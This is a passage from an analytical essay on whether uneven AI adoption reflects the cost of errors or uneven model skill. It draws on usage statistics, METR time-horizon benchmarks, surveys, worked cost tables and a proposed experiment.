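| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitoring email for urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

These examples fit the error-cost explanation, but they come from the extremes of the data. Across all the groups, few actions were both risky and highly autonomous. Most actions carried little risk, however, and autonomy varied widely among them, so something other than risk must determine how much freedom an agent gets in low-risk actions.

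About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests or simulations. Claude's risk scores may also miss what matters to the user. For example, cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2, which seems low if the money is real.

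Two other findings fit less well. People were involved in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks carry more risk, people are supervising the riskier work less, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Anthropic also reported in the March edition of its Economic Index that automated trading and market work had at least doubled its share of API use in three months. That category includes watching markets and proposing investments, so a person may still place many of the trades.

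Businesses also delegate more when they build AI into their own software. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its API as automation, compared with about half of use in its chat product. The API is designed for software that runs by itself, while chat is designed for conversation, so this gap, like the one for blog posts, probably has more to do with the product than with how serious a mistake would be.

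### How people react to errors they have seen

To respond sensibly to error costs, people need a reasonable idea of how often errors happen. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing errors changes people's use of AI, in an experiment at Microsoft Research with 577 American adults.

Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers controlled whether participants saw one, three or five failures, and whether these were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance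 is worth.

| Errors seen | Average bid | Value if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors reduced use only slightly. The value in the last column falls by 20 cents from top to bottom, while the average bid fell by only six cents. After seeing few errors, people bid far less than the tool seemed to be worth, but after seeing many, they bid close to its value. Part of the shortfall may be reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted they could do it well. Some may also have disliked the risk of losing money.

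Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. In this setting at least, people did not penalise the AI for uneven performance.

Every failure in the experiment cost the same, so the results can't show how people respond when mistakes become more expensive. They do suggest that people adjust their use of AI only slightly when its success rate changes, so a firm could keep using a system that had become too unreliable, or avoid one that had become good enough.

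Companies may react differently. In the July survey, firms where a tested agent later failed were the most likely to remove people from the approval process, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. That looks like the opposite of the Microsoft result, but the survey compares different firms, not the same firm before and after a failure. Firms that use agents heavily have more opportunities to see one fail and more to gain from dropping human review. The sample was also small, at 108 firms according to Renascence.

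### Does safety require slow adoption?

The best-known case for expecting caution is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study with Rabanser. They argue that AI spreads slowly through high-consequence work because safety requires it. A model can score well in development and still fail in use, and complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. Organisations therefore need time to learn where a system fails and to build procedures around it, and regulators often require them to take that time. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

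Some of the evidence since then supports them. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6% said their companies fully trusted AI agents to run core processes alone (Lichtenberg, 2025). Two companies that sell such technology sponsored the survey. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) advises banks to work out what an error would cost and who could intervene before delegating anything, because an agent's capabilities are only part of the decision.

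But attitudes can change quickly. In August 2025, nearly all the firms PYMNTS (2026) surveyed refused to give agents meaningful authority, yet by November nearly 40% of product leaders were willing to give them some. Driverless taxis, once the standard example of slow adoption, now operate at scale. About a third of the agent-using firms in VentureBeat's August survey already let agents make production changes without review, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

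Fast adoption would show that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the pace, but not that the pace was safe. Many tested agents later failed in front of customers, which suggests that some firms moved too soon. Anthropic's command-approval experiment is a better challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety, because it suggests that having a person approve each step can be more dangerous than using an automated check. But a firm still has to test the automated check before relying on it, which also takes time.

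Slow adoption also has causes unrelated to the consequences of errors. A bank may have to satisfy identity and fraud laws however accurate the agent is. Habit matters too, as Claude Code users grant more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew steadily longer between October 2025 and January 2026, and did not jump when new models came out, as they would have if the models' skill had been the only limit.

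Connecting an agent to a company's systems can take a long time. Lorica reports that the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI trial projects had never reached widespread use. Lorica also reports that Tottenham Hotspur, an English football club, spent about two years combining customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent to answer fans' questions. Mistakes in answering those questions rarely do much harm, so the delay had little to do with error costs.

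## Whether error costs or skill explain the unevenness

Habit, fraud rules and old software all affect how much people use AI, so usage alone can't show whether error costs explain its unevenness. The strong version of the claim, in which error costs explain all of it, rests on this argument:

1. People find a system useful for a task only if its success rate is above the one the task requires.
2. The required success rate differs greatly from task to task.
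3. AI is about equally skilled at all these tasks.
4. Therefore, AI is useful for some tasks and not for others because of what its errors cost.

A system's usefulness depends roughly on whether it reaches the required success rate, though a company may be happy to use one that falls short if its customers bear the losses.

There is good evidence that tasks need very different success rates. The office needs 20% for letters and 99.9% for unchecked payments, and METR (2026) estimates that some tasks that are hard to check and depend on reliability need at least 98% to be worth automating. But some of the differences attributed to expensive errors in the strong claim may come from small benefits instead. If a success saves only five cents, a task needs a 99% success rate to break even, even when a mistake costs only $5.

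The argument depends most on the premise that skill is roughly even, and that premise has the most evidence against it.

### The same standard for every task

One way to test that premise is to set the same success rate for every task and see whether the unevenness disappears. METR did this in its 2025 comparison of fields by estimating models' 50% time horizons on each of nine existing benchmarks. Failing a benchmark task harms nobody, so the consequences of failure can't explain differences in the scores.

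Leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen or working through web pages. If a model had horizons of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, then with the slope METR assumed, it would complete 88% of software tasks that take a person ten minutes, but only 20% of computer-use tasks of the same length.

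Poor mouse control may be part of the reason. OSWorld, which introduced the benchmark that uses screen images, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page directly, so clicking probably isn't the whole problem.

The size of the gap is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It also based OSWorld's human times on the length of demonstrations. If computer-use tasks barely get harder between 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's software tasks, a model could get much of the way from 2 minutes to 100 quite easily. Still, METR's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of at least 40 for there to be no gap.

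Since then, software horizons have grown from about 100 minutes to about a working week. Cotra reports that they more than doubled in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In 2025, computer-use horizons were doubling about as fast as the others but were roughly two years behind. If software horizons are now 40 hours and still 40 to 100 times as long as computer-use horizons, the latter are between 24 minutes and an hour, which is enough for many small office tasks. METR repeated that ratio in January 2026 and mentioned poor perception as a cause, but it was citing the 2025 comparison, so the ratio today could be quite different.

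Performance varies a great deal even within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents contribute to the company's own research and where they remain uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). These figures measure how often the agents succeed or fail, so they don't depend on how much a failure costs OpenAI.

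How well defined the work is also seems to matter. Naam calculates that, for the same models at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation is rough, but a difference in error costs can't explain these gaps, because all the horizons refer to 80% success.

#### What "equally skilled" means

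Some tasks are harder for people too, so unequal success rates don't prove that skill is uneven. Comparing skill across tasks requires a common scale, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has none. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same difference in temperature, a benchmark point doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in capability.

Morris and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing models with people. A model that is equally far above or below human performance on every task gets a jaggedness index of zero. If the strong claim is true, the index should be near zero. Time horizons also use people as the reference, because they measure a task in either field by how long it takes a person. METR's gap between the two fields is therefore evidence of uneven skill relative to people.

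Morris and colleagues also consider building a jaggedness profile from the tasks people use models for. Such a profile might help policymakers, but it would be a poor test of the strong claim, because error costs already influence what people use AI for.

### Cheap mistakes and weak results

AI can look weak even where mistakes do little harm, which suggests that error costs don't explain all of the unevenness. METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of only about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world, though a spoilt cup costs almost nothing. The equipment may partly explain this result, and the model is over a year old.

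METR's November 2026 tests, an update by Kinniment and colleagues, provide newer examples from work that calls for judgement, as Newsroom America reports. In one task, models designed new evaluations (tests of what AI can do), and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

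Mistakes in these tasks do very little damage. A researcher can throw away a bad design, and nobody loses money when a model overrates a philosophical argument.

A defender of the strong claim could answer that bad designs waste the time of the experts who read them. Suppose a useful evaluation saves a researcher 80 hours and reading a design takes one hour. Asking models for designs then saves time overall if more than one in 80 is useful. That success rate is very low, but a small test can't show that models fall below it. Twenty useless designs in a row would show only that the success rate is probably below 14%.

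The philosophical arguments are therefore better evidence. People did the same task, where errors were just as harmless, and did it better.

This weakness may be shrinking. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The researchers found none of the designs useful, so a model can presumably clear the bar without producing a useful design.

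### Proofs, where one gap is fatal

Mathematics looks like a counterexample to the idea that AI is weak wherever everything has to be right. In 2026 AI systems proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science, even though a single gap ruins a proof. Even a system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would usually fail at a 1,000-step proof if it never repaired its mistakes.

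One reply is that failed attempts do little harm when something catches them. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A system that uses one can discard any number of failed proofs before anyone sees them, and it needs only one that passes.

Failed tries and undetected errors do different amounts of harm. If each try costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *a*/*p* on average. At $10 a try and one success in 1,000, that is $10,000, which is little to pay for an important theorem. If an expert had to spend a week reading each try instead, a success would take about 19 years of work. An undetected error could waste far more than either, because other mathematicians might spend years building on a false result.

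When a system rarely succeeds, it also needs an extremely good checker. Suppose the checker accepts every correct proof and catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

With one correct attempt in 1,000, this gives:

| Share of wrong attempts the checker catches | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|
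| 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.9999% | 0.1% |

A human referee who caught 99.9% of bad proofs would be remarkable, but half the proofs they accepted would still be wrong. Proof checkers can do much better because they apply the rules mechanically to every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original conjecture, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

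The office's unchecked payments have no such protection. Once the money has gone, a failed try and an undetected error are the same event.

Proofs therefore don't contradict the error-cost explanation, provided it counts undetected errors and not failed attempts. But producing a proof also takes skill, even when failed attempts are inexpensive. If a theorem were worth $1 million and each attempt cost $10, trying would break even at one success in 100,000, but a program that strung symbols together at random would succeed far less often than that. Proof checkers are decades old and made failed attempts inexpensive long before AI could prove a famous conjecture, so the systems also had to become more skilled.

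### How a small gap in skill becomes a large gap in use

The weak version of the claim, that error costs enlarge or hide differences in skill, doesn't need skill to be even.

Suppose the office has one system for paying invoices and refunding customers. It is right on 99.5% of invoices and 98% of refunds, and each success saves $2. If a mistake in either job costs $198, the system must be right 99% of the time to break even on each job.

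| Job | Success rate | Average value if a mistake costs $1 | Average value if a mistake costs $198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 99.5% | $1.985 | $1.00 |
| Refunds | 98% | $1.94 | −$2.00 |

When a mistake costs $1, the gain from automating invoices and refunds differs by less than five cents an item, and the office automates both. When a mistake costs $198, the office gains $10,000 by automating 10,000 invoices but would lose $20,000 by automating 10,000 refunds, so it automates only the invoices. Staff will then say the system is excellent at invoices and useless for refunds.

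How small the gap in skill seems depends on the measure. The system's success rate is only 1.5 percentage points lower on refunds, but it makes four times as many mistakes on them, 200 in 10,000 compared with 50. People will tend to attribute the office's decision to error costs if they compare success rates, and to skill if they compare error rates.

Nobody can say what percentage of the unevenness comes from error costs and what percentage from skill, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The office would automate both jobs if mistakes cost little, or if accuracy on refunds rose to 99.5%, so either change alone would remove the whole difference.

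If a mistake cost $1,998, the requirement would be 99.9% and the office would automate neither job. The system would look equally bad at both, even though it would still be better at invoices.

The way a company divides up work can also hide skill. In Coey's simple model, the output of a job is the product of how well someone does each part. Suppose a job has three parts and a person succeeds at each 90% of the time, while an AI succeeds at two of them 99% of the time and at the third only 50%.

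| Who does the work | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| Person does everything | 73% |
| AI does everything | 49% |
| AI does its two best parts, person does the third | 88% |

A company that can only hand over the whole job will conclude that the AI is worse than the person, even though the AI is better at two of the three parts. Coey expects companies to split messy jobs into separate parts for this reason. This is cheapest when the AI can recognise which parts a person would do better and pass them on.

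### When costly errors hold skill back

Error costs can also affect skill itself, because systems learn partly by failing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when failures cost little and a program can grade each attempt. If a system had to make 1,000 mistakes to learn a job, the mistakes would cost almost nothing if they were failed software tests, but $2 million if they were wrong payments of $2,000 each.

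Recent progress fits this pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. METR (2026) similarly limited its praise for Claude Mythos 5.2, calling it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". Developers also chose to concentrate on programming and mathematics, so easy checking is unlikely to be the only cause.

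Someone could use this to defend the strong claim by arguing that error costs came first and differences in skill followed. That may be part of the history, but anyone who argues this accepts that skill is uneven now. If wrong payments suddenly became harmless, a model that had never practised making payments would still be bad at it.

Error costs can't explain the full history either. A wrong philosophical argument is harmless but difficult to mark, so the obstacle to training is the lack of a reliable check. Failures in computer-use benchmarks are harmless and software can mark the results, yet computer use was about two years behind. Developers can also avoid high error costs by letting systems practise on copies. The office could run last year's invoices through its system without sending any money, although a driving simulator is a less perfect copy of a street.

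Skill also affects error costs. METR warns that an AI that needs half as many human interventions may not save half the work, because it will probably fail in more complicated ways. If errors became half as common but took twice as long to fix, the office would spend just as much time on them, and staff might think the system hadn't improved.

### Is reliability part of skill?

Another defence of the strong claim is that AI knows how to do nearly everything, and only its reliability is uneven. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave this view some support, reporting that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps.

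Coey distinguishes between best-case and worst-case performance. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success at one task and 99.9% at another, with each try independent.

| Success rate | At least one success in ten tries | Success in all ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Practically 100% | 35% |
| 99.9% | Practically 100% | 99% |

The system's best work is equally good on both tasks, but it is much more reliable on one of them. Someone who needs a single proof can reasonably ignore the failures, but an office that pays thousands of invoices can't.

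But most people would call this a difference in skill. Nobody would consider two pilots equally skilled if one landed safely 90% of the time and the other 99.9%, even if their best landings were identical. When work is either right or wrong, skill mostly means succeeding reliably. Other aspects of reliability, such as how much harm an agent does when it fails, are more distinct from skill, so Rabanser and colleagues had good reason to measure them separately from accuracy.

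Skill would still be uneven if it meant only best-case performance. METR's researchers found no useful evaluation among all the designs the models produced, so the models' best case on that task was poor too. Agents also tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so more tries often don't help.

Coey also argues against judging AI by its worst work across all tasks. If a model's abilities are very uneven, it will be far better than people at most things by the time its weakest ability reaches human level, so anyone who waits for that moment will learn very late how capable AI has become. The office only needs to know how the system performs on the worst invoices it is likely to get, because a model's trouble with philosophical arguments doesn't affect whether it can pay invoices.

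### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate error costs from skill, researchers would have to vary each while holding the other fixed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did something similar for skill. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for further training a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, differences between tasks can't explain the result.

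A fuller experiment could use four tasks, such as drafting replies, matching invoices, filling in forms on a screen and scoring arguments. Researchers would first measure how often an AI gets each task right. They would then ask people to decide, for each item, whether to accept the AI's answer unchecked or skip the item. Accepting a right answer would earn a fixed reward, and accepting a wrong one would carry a randomly set penalty. Researchers could then compare how often people accept the AI's answers under different penalties within one task, to see the effect of error costs, and across tasks under the same penalty, to see the effect of skill.

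Suppose the AI's success rates on the four tasks were 90%, 95%, 98% and 99.5%. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the rate were instead 98% on all four.

| Penalty for each $1 of reward | Required success rate | Tasks worth delegating, uneven skill | Tasks worth delegating, even skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| $24 | 96% | 2 | 4 |
| $99 | 99% | 1 | 0 |
| $999 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |

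If AI is equally skilled at all four tasks, people should delegate either all of them or none at each penalty. If its skill is uneven, AI should look equally useful for all four tasks when the penalty for a mistake is small, equally useless when it is very large, and more useful for some tasks than others only in between. If error costs have no effect, people should delegate the same tasks at every penalty.

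The researchers would need about 860 attempts at each task to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 98% success rate from a 99.5% one at the usual 5% significance level. They could keep the penalties affordable by setting the reward at one cent, which would make the largest penalty $9.99.

They would also need everyone to judge the same stored answers, because an AI might work differently if someone told it the stakes. The tasks should be about equally hard for people, or a difference between them would be weak evidence about whether AI is uneven by human standards. Participants should also see the AI's record on each task before they choose. In the Microsoft experiment, people adjusted their bids only slightly when the success rate changed, so researchers should compare people's choices with the most profitable ones. If people avoided a task that the AI did well enough to be worth delegating,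 skill and error costs alone could not explain their choice, and the cause would be mistrust or dislike of risk.

This design would miss the effect of error costs on training, because the participants would be using a finished model. To measure that effect, a developer could train two copies of a small model on the same task, with no limit on the first copy's mistakes, and stop training the second once its mistakes reached a fixed total. Testing both on new examples would show how much the limit had reduced the second copy's skill.
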